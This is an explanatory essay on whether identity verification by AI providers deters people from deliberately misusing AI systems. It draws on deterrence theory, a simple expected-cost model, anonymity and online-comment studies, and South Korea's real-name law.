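# Does identity verification deter people from deliberately misusing AI systems?

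## How an identity check could deter misuse of AI

Identity verification means checking that an account holder is a particular real person or organisation, usually with an official document and a live photograph. Banks and insurers have long relied on it, but companies that sell access to AI systems adopted it only recently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced an ID check for organisations that wanted its most advanced models and said the aim was to reduce unsafe use, as Singh reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (2025). Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, now asks some users for a passport or driving licence and a selfie. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said that the requirement would apply only to a small subset of users, those whose accounts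 the company had flagged but not banned.

Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* gives several reasons for the checks, listing the prevention of abuse first. Abuse here means deliberate misuse, which is knowingly using an AI system to do or prepare harm, as opposed to accident or carelessness. Some writers assume that identity checks discourage it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controlling the computing power behind AI, argues that tying access to verified identities creates a "traceable system that deters misuse", and cites the success of customer checks in finance as support. OpenAI is more guarded in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for Daybreak, its programme for vetted security professionals. It states that identification reduces the risk but is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

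Nobody appears to have tested either statement in a controlled study of AI users. The available evidence comes from neighbouring fields, such as real-name laws for websites and customer checks in banking, and it covers harms as well as benefits. People give up privacy when they hand over documents, and some stop doing lawful and useful things because they fear being identified or punished, which is known as a chilling effect.

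### What a check establishes

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines identity proofing as linking the user of an online service to a real-life person "to some degree of assurance". The checker has to establish that the claimed identity belongs to only one person, that the identity document is genuine and its details are accurate, and that the applicant is the document's rightful owner. The checker can compare a live selfie with the portrait on the document to help establish ownership.

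Organisations face more paperwork. Anthropic asks a business for its legal name, address and registration number, and for the photo ID of the person applying on its behalf. According to its *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may check a company's details against official registration or tax records and may ask how the company intends to use OpenAI's models.

Temoshok and colleagues list known ways to defeat an identity check, including forged driving licences, stolen passports, invented people with supporting records, and deepfake video that imitates the face on a stolen licence. They also describe a victim who sends identity documents to an attacker posing as a potential employer.

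Even if the check works perfectly, the provider learns nothing about intent, because a person who plans a fraud can hold a valid passport. Asking about intended use helps only if the applicant answers honestly. The provider also doesn't learn who will use the account later, because a login shows only that somebody controls the password or device attached to it. The companion volume on logins in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) states that its protections address theft and that "very few technical controls" can detect or prevent deliberate login sharing by an account holder. A real person can therefore act as a stand-in account holder, passing the check so that someone else can use the account.

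Since September 2026, OpenAI has also required individual members of the scheme for its most sensitive cybersecurity access to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This makes an account much harder to steal, but a willing accomplice can still hand over the device.

### Four effects that look alike

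If misuse of a service falls by half after the provider introduces an identity check, the drop may have several different causes.

Some people may have refrained from misusing AI because they expected to be caught and punished. This is deterrence in the proper sense, and it depends on how likely people think they are to be caught and punished.

Exclusion works whatever people expect about punishment, because it keeps out anyone who cannot or will not pass the check. Those people are not necessarily dangerous. In October 2026, Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, reported losing their Claude accounts after identity checks, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed use by under-18s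 and sign-ups from unsupported locations as grounds for a ban after verification. So a check may remove many accounts for reasons unrelated to misuse.

An identity check also lets the provider or the police trace a person after misuse, although tracing doesn't stop the misuse as it happens. This can help investigators even if the check deterred nobody. Tracing helps deter would-be misusers only if they know about it and take it seriously.

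Finally, the misuse may have moved to another service, account or method, which is called displacement. One obvious destination is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without an account with its maker. In *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the analyst firm Forrester expects the checks to deter hacking and make users easier to track, but says some users may switch to vendors without checks or run models themselves. Forrester has no measurements behind these forecasts, but they show how one policy could plausibly produce several of these effects at once. A provider that counts only the abuse on its own service cannot tell deterrence from exclusion or displacement.

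### Traceability, durability and connectedness

The word "anonymous" is also too broad. *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (Moore, Fredheim and colleagues, 2020), a study of comments on a news site, divides online identity into three dimensions.

Traceability is whether observers can link online activity to a real person. For an AI service, the relevant observers are the provider and the authorities. Moore and colleagues stress that traceability is separate from disclosure to other users. For example, the security services can still identify a commenter who uses a pseudonym. Engineers can design systems to keep the two separate. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese national identity layer for AI agents (programs that act on someone's behalf) that hides the person behind each agent from businesses and lets only a lawfully authorised authority identify them.

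Durability is how hard it is to drop one online identity and start again under another. Where new names are easy to get, a person with a bad reputation can switch to a new one. Registration and verification make this slower and more troublesome, though Moore and colleagues note that it remains possible. A durable identity doesn't require a real name, since a lasting pseudonym that is hard to replace also gives its owner something to lose.

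Connectedness is whether what someone does in one setting becomes known in other parts of their life, to family or colleagues for instance.

An identity check at an AI company raises traceability. It also raises durability, especially under a rule like OpenAI's, which lets an individual verify only one account or organisation. It does almost nothing for connectedness, because conversations with a chatbot are normally private, so acquaintances don't see them. This difference matters when using evidence from elsewhere, such as forums that put real names beside comments. Those forums change connectedness as well, so any improvement in behaviour may come from embarrassment in front of friends. Nagin observes in *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and punishment, that censure by friends and family and the loss of social standing may hurt an offender far more than the legal penalty. An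 AI user faces those consequences only if the misuse later becomes known.

### The expected cost of misuse

Criminologists and economists commonly treat deterrence as a matter of choice. People weigh what they would gain from an offence against what it might cost them, as explained in NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US National Institute of Justice. Applied to an AI account, the cost side looks like this:

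expected cost of misuse = d × a × s × S + c

Here d is the chance that someone detects the misuse, a is the chance that a detected act is linked to a person, and s is the chance that a sanction follows. S is the size of the sanction, and c is the money, time and trouble it takes to get access. In this model, a person goes ahead with the misuse when the expected gain is larger than the total.

The multiplication reflects Nagin's point about criminal justice that the certainty of punishment is a product of conditional probabilities, such as the probability of arrest given a crime and of conviction given prosecution. If any one of them is close to zero, raising the others achieves little.

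Identity verification mainly raises the chance of identifying a misuser (a) and the time and money that misuse takes (c). A passport identifies a person far better than a throwaway email address does. Everybody must spend time on the check, and a misuser who wants to hide must also pay for a forged document or a stand-in. Verification does little to raise the chance of detecting misuse (d). Noticing that someone is asking for help with malware depends on monitoring their requests, although a limit of one account per person may make it harder to spread a suspicious job over many accounts. The chance of a sanction depends largely on what providers and prosecutors are willing and able to do. Verification somewhat increases the severity of a sanction (S), since a ban is harsher when the banned person cannot open a new account.

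Some invented numbers show how much this could be worth.

| Situation | d | a | s | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair monitoring, no check | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.6% |
| Fair monitoring, identity check | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.8% |
| Weak monitoring, no check | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06% |
| Weak monitoring, identity check | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18% |

In both settings the check triples the chance of punishment. Under weak monitoring, that may not deter anyone, because a misuser still escapes more than 99.8% of the time. Improving detection from 0.01 to 0.10, with no change to identity checks, would multiply the risk of punishment by ten. Because a cannot exceed 1, a provider that can already trace most accounts through payment records has less to gain from asking for passports.

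Suppose that punishment would be as bad for the misuser as losing $50,000. The check then raises the expected penalty from $300 to $900 under fair monitoring, and from $30 to $90 under weak monitoring. If we assume that buying a stand-in's account brings a back down to 0.30, the purchase is worthwhile at any price below $600 under fair monitoring, or below $60 under weak monitoring. So where such accounts are for sale, their price limits how much the check can add to the cost of misuse.

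### Certainty and severity

Tripling a has the same effect in the formula as tripling S. Durlauf and Nagin consider the corresponding problem for prisons. They hold the product of the chance of punishment and the length of the sentence constant, and ask which combination of the two a policymaker should choose. The evidence suggests that the choice matters a good deal.

Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. When prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, sought much longer federal sentences for gun crimes by people with felony records, researchers found no apparent deterrent effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, however, people with two convictions that counted as strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group with one, but the added years in prison probably far outweighed the benefit. By contrast,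 in a randomised experiment that roughly doubled police patrols at high-crime spots, total crime calls fell by 6% to 13%.

This finding probably gives only limited support to identity checks, which work by making punishment more certain. It concerns the certainty of apprehension almost exclusively, and Nagin warns that equal changes at different stages of the process leading to punishment need not deter equally. He also attributes most of the deterrent effect of policing to officers acting as sentinels, whose visible presence stops people from offending in the first place. There is less evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others, and he doubts that better investigation raises the risk of arrest very much. A file of verified identities mostly helps with investigation. The request for a passport is visible before any misuse, but a user typically sees it only once.

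People can respond weakly even when they think punishment has become more likely. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2024) agrees that the perceived certainty of punishment shapes behaviour more than any other factor, but reports that researchers regard deterrence as a costly way to achieve minor gains in compliance. In one study in Nagin's review, young American men reached the age at which adult courts would try them, and their own estimate of the chance of jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points. The researcher found no convincing evidence that they offended less. The identity check in the example above adds at most 1.2 points. However, car theft is a poor model of AI misuse, and the threefold rise in that example might influence someone who thinks in ratios.

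For the certainty of being caught to deter people, the consequence must also be unpleasant. Nagin discusses a randomised trial in which the imminent threat of even a short jail term gave people a powerful incentive to pay their court-ordered fines. If the worst a misuser expects is to lose a cheap chatbot subscription, even near-certain detection may not deter them much.

### When misuse moves elsewhere

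The formula describes a choice between misusing one service and doing nothing, but real misusers have other options. Suppose 1,000 people would each do one unit of harm by misusing a service, and the provider introduces an identity check. In response, 250 give up, 350 move to a tool with which they can do only 60% as much harm, and 400 carry on as before. The check prevents 250 units of harm from those who gave up and 140 from those who moved (350 × 0.4), for a total of 390 units out of 1,000.

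The provider sees misuse on its own service fall by 60%, from 1,000 people to 400, but harm in the world falls by only 39%. If the other tool were just as useful for doing harm, the reduction in harm would shrink to 250 units. The check would increase total harm only if the other tool were more than 1.7 times as harmful as the original. That is conceivable if the other tool has no safeguards, and people who run a model on their own computers also escape the provider's monitoring.

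Criminologists' findings on displacement in the physical world are fairly encouraging. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises police that displacement is the exception, and that where it occurs it tends to be smaller than the gains. It cites a 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers, who found the opposite effect, diffusion of benefit, equally likely. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* defines diffusion of benefit as a fall in crime at nearby places and times that the measure did not target.

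This may not apply as well to AI. A burglar who leaves a well-policed street has to travel and learn a new neighbourhood, while an AI user may only have to open another website. How far it applies depends on how good the alternatives are and how easily people can reach them.

### Impulsive, opportunistic and determined misusers

Whether people respond to an identity check by giving up, moving elsewhere or carrying on will depend on what sort of people they are. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, argues in *Certainty as a foundation for justice* that a high certainty of punishment helps to separate would-be offenders who respond to deterrence from those who do not. For AI, it is useful to draw the line in two places.

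Impulsive misusers act in anger or on a whim, so they are unlikely to estimate the chance that a detected act leads to a sanction, but ten minutes of hunting for a passport might be enough to stop them. Opportunistic misusers, who would do harm if it were easy and safe, fit the formula best. If a check makes misuse harder or riskier, they may stop or switch to the nearest alternative. Determined misusers have a goal and are willing to spend time and money on it, so they will respond to a check by looking for someone to verify for them, a stolen document or an open-weight model.

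These groups don't do equal amounts of harm. If the 250 people who gave up in the example were impulsive users who would each have done only 0.2 units of harm, the total without the check would be 800 units, and the check would prevent 190 of them, or about 24%.

The available evidence also comes from different groups of people. Studies of abusive comments mostly cover people acting on impulse, while real-name laws apply to whole populations of internet users, most of whom mean no harm. Age checks on pornography sites mostly affect people who are doing nothing illegal. They show how readily people take an easy alternative, so they are most informative about opportunists. Banks and cloud companies face professional criminals as well as casual cheats. The AI misuse that companies have chosen to publicise probably overrepresents determined users, since companies would seldom report on an angry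 user who typed one bad request and gave up.

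## Anonymity and abuse: laboratory studies and news comments

Psychologists studied how anonymity affects behaviour long before the internet, and later researchers applied their ideas to chat rooms and news comments. This research bears directly on the common belief that people behave better when others know who they are. Much of it concerns insults and threats, which people often write on impulse.

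### Losing oneself or following the group

Deindividuation theory holds that people in an anonymous crowd lose some of their sense of self, and with it their self-control. The idea goes back to Gustave Le Bon, who wrote about crowds in the 1890s. *Deindividuation From Le Bon to the Social Identity Model of Deindividuation Effects* (Vilanova et al., 2017) describes a 1969 test of the theory by the psychologist Philip Zimbardo, who asked people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Participants whose identity he had concealed gave longer shocks than identifiable participants. When Zimbardo repeated the experiment with Belgian soldiers, he found the opposite. He suggested that the soldiers, who were used to uniforms and name tags, felt isolated and self-conscious under a hood.

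A Halloween experiment fits the theory better. In *Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters*, Diener, Beaman and colleagues secretly observed more than 1,300 children who had a chance to steal candy and money. Children stole more when they were anonymous, and also when they were in a group. The adults removed a child's anonymity by asking for the child's name and address, much as an identity check does. But children who gave a neighbour these details may have expected their parents to hear about a theft, so the question probably raised connectedness as well as traceability.

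The psychologist John Suler extended this line of thought to the internet in 2004. He described an "online disinhibition effect", the tendency to say things online that one would hold back in person. It can be benign, as when people confide in strangers, or toxic, as when they insult others. Suler listed six causes, including anonymity, invisibility and the delay between messages. According to AURA Lab's *online disinhibition effect*, he based the idea on observing chat rooms, email and online communities, without a controlled experiment.

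Stephen Reicher, Russell Spears and Tom Postmes proposed a rival account, the social identity model of deindividuation effects. In their view, anonymous people keep their identity, but because their individual differences are hidden, they think of themselves more as members of a group and follow its norms more closely, whether those norms are good or bad. *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts* (Huang and Li, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants dressed as nurses gave fewer shocks than participants in Ku Klux Klan robes.

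*Group Identity, Social Influence and Collective Action Online* (Spears and Postmes, 2013) describes a test of the model in online discussion. Researchers covertly primed groups of participants to favour either efficiency or patient care, then had them debate which a hospital should put first. The primed norm had more influence on groups that did not see portraits of their members than on groups that did.

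The two theories predict different effects from identity checks. If anonymity weakens self-control, identifying people should improve their behaviour almost anywhere. If it strengthens group norms, the effect depends on the group, and identifying the members of a friendly forum might even make it slightly less friendly. Reicher, Spears and colleagues (2016), in *Disputing deindividuation*, conclude that the way to deal with bad group behaviour is to change the group's norms, not to treat its members as individuals.

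Pooled results favour the social identity model. In 1998, Postmes and Spears published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, covering mostly offline experiments. They found that people in "deindividuated" conditions conformed more to the norms of the particular situation, and found no general increase in antisocial behaviour. Huang and Li later pooled 13 articles on online groups and found that anonymity raised conformity slightly, with an average effect size of 0.16, where zero would mean no relationship. The effect was 0.33, which they call medium, when people could not see each other. They found no good evidence of an effect when only personal information was missing. Identity checks collect personal information, so even the better-supported theory gives little reason to expect them to change how people follow their group.

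### Being identifiable to an authority

These experiments mostly varied what group members knew about each other, whereas an AI company's identity check changes what an authority knows. Spears and Postmes treat anonymity towards a powerful outsider separately, because it lets people do things that the outsider would punish.

Reicher and a colleague tested this on university students. They asked about acts that students and staff both tolerated, such as missing an occasional lecture, acts that students tolerated but staff would punish, such as copying from another student's essay, and exam cheating, which neither group accepted. When staff could identify them, students were less willing to endorse the acts that only staff objected to. They never endorsed exam cheating, whether or not staff could identify them.

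Of the laboratory results, this comes closest to the case for identity checks, with the AI provider in the position of the staff. It suggests that being identifiable restrains people most when their own circle approves of something the authority would punish. A member of a forum where people swap fraud tips might be in that position. However, the students only said what they endorsed, and the staff had obvious power over them. A chatbot company has much less power over users who can easily go elsewhere.

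In 1982, the deindividuation researchers Prentice-Dunn and Rogers also separated two reasons why an anonymous person might misbehave, as Vilanova and colleagues explain. Someone who expects not to be held responsible may weigh the consequences and decide to go ahead, while someone whose attention is drawn away from their own thoughts and standards may act without much deliberation. The behaviour can look the same, but the formula for the expected cost of misuse describes only the first person's reasoning.

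The second route, through self-awareness, can have a large effect. Diener and Wallbom gave students a five-minute word test, left them for ten minutes, and secretly watched who carried on after time was up. Of the students who faced a mirror and heard a recording of their own voice, 7% cheated, compared with 71% of those who faced away from the mirror and heard strangers' voices. The mirror and recording made students more aware of themselves without making them easier to identify. A passport check completed months ago probably does little to make someone self-aware while they are typing a request.

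### Anonymity, invisibility and eye contact

People who talk online are usually anonymous, invisible and unable to make eye contact, all at once. In *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*, Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012) varied these three conditions independently, giving eight combinations. They put 142 Israeli students into random pairs and asked each pair to discuss a dilemma by online chat and agree on a solution. Some participants shared identifying details with their partner, some could see their partner's body from the side by webcam, and some kept up near-constant eye contact through close-up cameras. The researchers measured hostility using participants' own reports, expert ratings of the transcripts and text analysis.

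Lack of eye contact had the largest effect, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (F = 3.02, p < 0.01). Anonymity had no statistically significant effect by itself, but its effect depended on whether participants had eye contact (F = 2.09, p < 0.05). Scientific American reported that participants were twice as likely to be hostile when their eyes were hidden, and that even anonymous partners rarely made threats while they kept eye contact.

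This doesn't prove that anonymity is harmless. The experiment divided 142 people among eight combinations, with about 18 people, or nine pairs, in each, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. *Anonymity and Inhibition in Newspaper Comments* (Knustad and Johansson, 2021) reports that anonymity did influence how many threats participants made, though not how hostile they said they were. Also, "anonymous" here meant unknown to the other student. The researchers had recruited everyone and could presumably trace them all, so we can learn very little about traceability from the experiment.

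### Signed and unsigned comments

News sites offer far more data than laboratory studies, but without random assignment. In a 2014 study, Arthur Santana compared three news sites that allowed anonymous comments with eleven that required real names. He classed 53.3% of the anonymous comments as uncivil, and 28.7% of the real-name comments.

The gap of nearly 25 percentage points may not be due to real names alone, because the comments came from different newspapers, which may have had different readers and moderators. Dillon, Neo and Seely made a similar comparison and found the opposite. Discussions were less civil and polite on two sites that used Facebook accounts for commenting than on two sites that let people stay anonymous, according to Knustad and Johansson's review of the field.

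To avoid this problem, Knustad and Johansson compared comments posted under real names and pseudonyms on the same sites, using the Washington Post and the New York Times, which both let commenters choose. They took 1,400 comments on political articles from 2018 and 2019. Two coders, who did not know which kind of name each writer had used, judged whether each comment was toxic. The researchers defined toxicity broadly, to include sarcasm and hyperbole as well as threats and name-calling.

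Of the 1,181 anonymous comments, 30.7% were toxic, against 20.5% of the 219 signed ones. Knustad and Johansson call this association tiny (0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1). Before adjustment, the odds of a toxic comment were about 1.7 times as high for anonymous commenters. After adjustment for the newspaper, position in the thread, date and individual commenter, the ratio was 1.45 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.14). If anonymity made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The newspaper mattered more, with the odds of a toxic comment 2.6 times as high at the Washington Post. Knustad and Johansson think moderation may explain this.

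Even the small remaining gap may not be an effect of anonymity, because commenters chose how to sign. People who are willing to use their names may already be more careful writers, in which case requiring names would not make everyone else more careful. The researchers also could not verify that realistic names were real.

Self-selection matters in a different way when a site changes its rules, because some users may leave. Suppose 300 of a forum's 1,000 commenters are abusive, and the forum then requires real names. If 200 abusive commenters and 100 civil ones leave, the abusive share falls from 30% to 14% (100 out of 700), although nobody has started to behave better. The forum is more pleasant, but it has lost 100 civil commenters, and the 200 abusive ones may now be abusing people elsewhere.

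Some evidence suggests that much of the abuse comes from a fairly stable minority. Bor and Petersen ran eight studies of political hostility with 8,434 participants in all. They concluded that people who are hostile online are also hostile offline, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Could Anonymous Users Cause Malicious Commenters?*. Online discussion seems worse because these people are more visible there. If so, an identity rule is more likely to work by removing hostile people than by reforming them.

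Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, examined comments on a German petition site and found that people who gave their names were more aggressive than those who stayed anonymous. They argue that people who join in public outrage often believe they are defending a social norm, and so have little reason to hide. This finding fits the social identity model better than deindividuation theory, because the aggression follows the protesting group's norms.

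### Three identity rules at the Huffington Post

The Huffington Post, an American news site, changed its identity rules twice in six months, so researchers could follow some of the same people under different rules. Moore and colleagues collected more than 45 million comments on over 50,000 articles, starting in January 2013.

At first, anyone could comment under any name. Moderators could block an abusive account, but its owner could open another. In December 2013 the site began requiring commenters to authenticate through a Facebook account. They could still use a pseudonym in public, but anyone moderators had blocked needed a new Facebook account to return. In June 2014 the site handed its comment section over to Facebook. People's Facebook names and pictures then appeared beside their comments, which could also appear on their Facebook pages.

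| | Until December 2013 | December 2013 to June 2014 | From June 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name on display | Any name | Any name, usually a pseudonym | Facebook name |
| Durability | Low | Higher | Higher |
| Connectedness | Low | Low | High |
| Complexity of comments | Lowest | Highest | In between |
| Offensive language | Most | Least | Rose again |

The researchers measured "cognitive complexity", which is meant to show how far a writer considers different sides of an issue and connects them. Software counted ten kinds of words in each comment and combined the counts:

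complexity = Z(long words) + Z(causation) + Z(insight) + Z(discrepancy) + Z(inhibition) + Z(tentativeness) + Z(inclusion) − Z(exclusion) − Z(negation) − Z(certainty)

Causation words include "because", discrepancy words include "should", and tentative words include "perhaps". Z means that the researchers converted each count to the number of standard deviations above or below the average, so that all the counts are on a common scale. The score is high for a writer who gives reasons and hedges, and low for one who writes "no, absolutely not". The software counts words regardless of what the sentence means.

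Complexity rose after the first change. Since the departure of trolls and automated accounts could explain that, Moore and colleagues restricted the analysis to 47,657 users who commented both before and after it. They fitted this model:

complexity = β₀ + β₁R + β₂M + β₃RM + e

R is 0 before the change and 1 after it, M is the time between the comment and the change, and e is the variation the model doesn't explain. β₁ measures the jump at the moment of the change, and β₃ measures any shift in the trend afterwards. The jump was 0.24 points, and the trend improved slightly (β₃ = 0.05). Both results held when the researchers analyzed a shorter period.

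A rise of 0.24 is modest. The index is the sum of ten standardised scores, so an increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation in one score could produce it, even if the other nine did not change. For comparison, the authors cite a gap of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament.

They doubt that a change in the mix of commenters explains much of the improvement. Yet they also put the rise among all users at about 0.6 points, more than double the jump among those who stayed. The figures are not strictly comparable, since 0.6 seems to include gradual improvement over several months, but some of the overall improvement may still have come from changes in who was commenting.

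After the switch to Facebook names, complexity fell, though it stayed above its original level. The researchers could follow only 8,805 people through this change, all of whom had already displayed their Facebook picture on the Huffington Post. These people had already given up some anonymity, so the new rule probably revealed less about them than about other users. The fall in their scores seems to fit a change of audience better than the effect of simply being named. Moore and colleagues similarly suggest that people with a lasting pseudonym write for other commenters and may come to care about their reputation among them. When friends and relatives may be reading too, people may be less inclined to argue with strangers.

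A complex comment can still be uncivil. For example, "Perhaps you believe this because your education was inadequate" would score well on long words, causation, insight and tentativeness. The team had already studied civility in an earlier analysis by counting swear words and offensive terms. Moore writes in *Online anonymity* (2021) that offensive language dropped significantly after the first change, including among people who stayed. He compares this to the "broken windows" theory of crime, which holds that everyone behaves better in a tidier neighbourhood. The social identity model would predict much the same result, since the people who remained were now following a politer norm.

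In *The Impact of Commenting Systems on Civility*, his notes on a talk by the team, Bruns (2016) records that direct insults, of the form "you" followed by an insult, became more common even as offensive language declined overall. The middle phase, which used authenticated pseudonyms, was the most civil, and insults aimed at women fell by more than the average during it. Incivility rose again once comments went through Facebook.

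The number of people commenting also fell sharply. Moore and colleagues consider this partly a success, because the first change removed fake accounts and kept blocked users out. But comments dropped most on crime, politics and world issues, according to earlier work by the same team cited in *Changing Names in Online News Comments at the New York Times* (Sachar and Diakopoulos, 2016). People may have good reasons not to link their opinions on these topics to a Facebook account. Some of the fall may therefore have been a chilling effect, but nobody can say how much without knowing who left.

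Sachar and Diakopoulos's data suggest that most commenters keep the same name. The New York Times let people change their display name each time they commented, but only 0.32% of about four million comments involved a change, and only 2.3% of users ever used more than one name. A rule against throwaway names may therefore mainly affect a small minority, although these figures don't include people who opened several accounts.

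For AI companies, the first change at the Huffington Post is more informative than the second because the December 2013 rule, like a passport check at an AI company, made accounts harder to replace without making names public. Moore and colleagues deliberately left traceability out of their analysis, though, because companies or governments might have been able to trace users in every phase. The rule also made users easier to trace, so the improvement could have come from fear of being traced, from people valuing an account they couldn't easily replace, or from people seeing less abuse in the comments around them. The site moderated comments throughout, and the researchers don't know whether its moderation policy changed along with the identity rules.

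### Comment histories on Naver

A South Korean experiment came closer to isolating the effect of reputation. On 19 March 2020, with a day's notice, Naver, the country's largest web portal, began letting anyone click on a commenter and read that account's past comments. The site didn't reveal users' real names. Naver already required a mobile phone number to open an account, so the new policy left traceability largely unchanged.

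Kim, Han and Jiang (2022), in *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, used regression discontinuity to compare the number of comments before and after the policy's launch date. This method assumes that little else changed at that moment. Malicious comments fell, but so did all other kinds. The researchers regard the overall decline as a side effect of the policy. The effect was stronger among older women than among other users.

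Tone seems to have improved as well. Over several months around the change, the share of positive comments on Korean news videos rose by roughly a quarter on Naver relative to the same videos on YouTube, which did not show comment histories. So people appear to have changed what they posted because readers could now judge pseudonymous commenters by their past comments.

Naver's policy shows that a site can discourage abuse without collecting another identity document, and that the chilling effect doesn't depend on real names. People who had written nothing malicious may still have disliked strangers being able to read everything they had ever posted.

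### Why a chatbot is different

Nearly all the mechanisms in this research depend on an audience. Commenters adapt to the norms of a forum, care about their standing in it, or worry about what their friends will see. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a fraud has no such audience, so the reputation effects seen at the Huffington Post and Naver have no obvious counterpart in a private chat, beyond the risk of losing the account.

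The behaviour also differs, because insults are often impulsive, whereas a person who uses a model to build malware or run a scam may work at it for days. Prentice-Dunn and Rogers's distinction suggests that this person should be more sensitive to accountability than an angry commenter, because planning involves thinking about consequences. That favours identity checks, though someone who plans also has time to find someone else to pass the check.

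## Real-name laws in South Korea and China

From 2007 to 2012, South Korea required popular websites to check the identity of anyone who wanted to post. Readers still usually saw a nickname, so the law raised traceability but not connectedness. An AI company's identity check has much the same effect. China has similar rules, which now extend to AI services.

### How the Korean law grew

South Korea's real-name rules began with elections. After rumours and defamation spread widely online during the 2002 presidential campaign, a 2004 amendment to the election law required news sites to check the names of people who posted for or against a candidate during an election period. According to *정통망법상 본인확인제도의 한계와 문제점*, a Korean law article on the limits of the system, the check only compared a name with a resident registration number, which the state assigns to each citizen. It could not confirm that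 the person typing the number was its owner.

Several cases of online shaming around 2005 created pressure for a broader law. In the best-known case, a woman on the subway refused to clean up after her dog, a witness posted photographs, and within days internet users had published her identity and past (Cho and Kim, 2012, *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*). Parliament passed the broader law in January 2007, and it took effect that July.

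*Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*, the 2012 Constitutional Court of Korea ruling that ended the law, describes how it worked. The law at first covered portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. Most operators paid a credit bureau to match the user's name against a registration number, mobile phone number or credit card. They had to keep the record until six months after the post came down, so they could have to keep it indefinitely if nobody deleted the post. An operator who defied an order to comply risked a fine of up to 30 million won. According to Cho and Kim, people who committed online libel faced up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, then about $20,000.

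In October 2008 the actress Choi Jin-sil died in an apparent suicide, and her family and friends said online harassment had distressed her. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, moved quickly to extend the checks (Kim, 2008, *More Limits Planned on Internet Anonymity*). From 2009 the law applied to every type of site with at least 100,000 daily users. The number of sites covered rose from 37 in 2008 to 153 in 2009. Blogs, personal home pages, members-only sites and social networks remained exempt because the regulator regarded them as private.

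Cho and Kim note that most large Korean sites already checked registration numbers when people signed up, so existing members did not have to do anything when the law took effect in July 2007. The operators could already have traced many of these people. The law may therefore have only slightly raised the true chance of linking an act to a person (a in the formula for the expected cost of misuse). It probably raised users' awareness of that chance more, since it attracted a great deal of publicity. Any improvement in behaviour may have come largely from reminding people that they could already be traced.

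The first signs were discouraging. Naver and Daum, South Korea's two leading portals, began checking users' identities on 1 July 2007 as a trial. Later that month the Taliban kidnapped 23 Koreans in Afghanistan, and commenters on Korean portals called for the hostages' execution. Kim (2007), in *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System*, reported that the ministry in charge worried that the system wasn't working. But a few weeks of posts about one shocking event can't show whether the checks deterred abuse, because nobody knows how much worse the posts would have been without them.

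### Two forums before and after the law

Cho and Kim made a more careful comparison, using political posts from two forums that the law covered. One belonged to a large portal and displayed nicknames. The other belonged to a leading newspaper and had displayed real names even before the law. They used software to search the posts for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions, such as vulgar nicknames for the president and rude phrases aimed at opponents in a debate.

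The researchers compared the 60 days before the law with the 60 days after it. They made the same comparison around 31 July 2006, when no law had changed, to see how much the figures might vary anyway. The table shows the share of posts that contained each kind of language.

| | 2007, before the law | 2007, after the law | 2006, first 60 days | 2006, next 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, swearing | 5.16% | 3.71% | 5.95% | 6.68% |
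| Nickname forum, slander | 31.19% | 22.73% as printed (about 27.7% from the counts) | 29.16% | 33.47% |
| Real-name forum, swearing | 4.66% | 4.71% | 6.88% | 5.17% |
| Real-name forum, slander | 18.85% | 17.67% | 21.62% | 17.84% |

The printed figure of 22.73% looks like a mistake. Cho and Kim also give the number and share of slanderous posts for each group of users, which work out to about 5,374 slanderous posts a month out of roughly 19,400, or 27.7%. So slander on the nickname forum probably fell by about 3.5 percentage points, not the 8.5 points that the printed total implies.

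Swearing there fell by 1.45 points in 2007, whereas it had risen by 0.73 points in the same season of 2006. If 2007 would otherwise have followed the pattern of 2006, the law reduced swearing by 2.18 points:

(3.71 − 5.16) − (6.68 − 5.95) = −2.18

The same calculation for slander, using the corrected figure, gives a reduction of about 7.8 points. The real-name forum hardly changed after the law, which Cho and Kim take as a sign that the law affected only people who had previously felt anonymous.

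The share of swearing on the real-name forum fell by 1.71 points in 2006, when there was no new law. That is a larger fall than the nickname forum saw in 2007. Political news can evidently shift these figures as much as the law appears to have done. With only one nickname forum and one comparison year, it is hard to be confident that the law caused the whole improvement.

Over six months, the share of posts with swearing on the nickname forum fell from 5.58% to 3.26%. But the number of posts with swearing rose from 1,025 to 1,351 a month, because total posts grew from about 18,000 to 44,000 a month as the December 2007 presidential election approached.

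### Who changed their behaviour?

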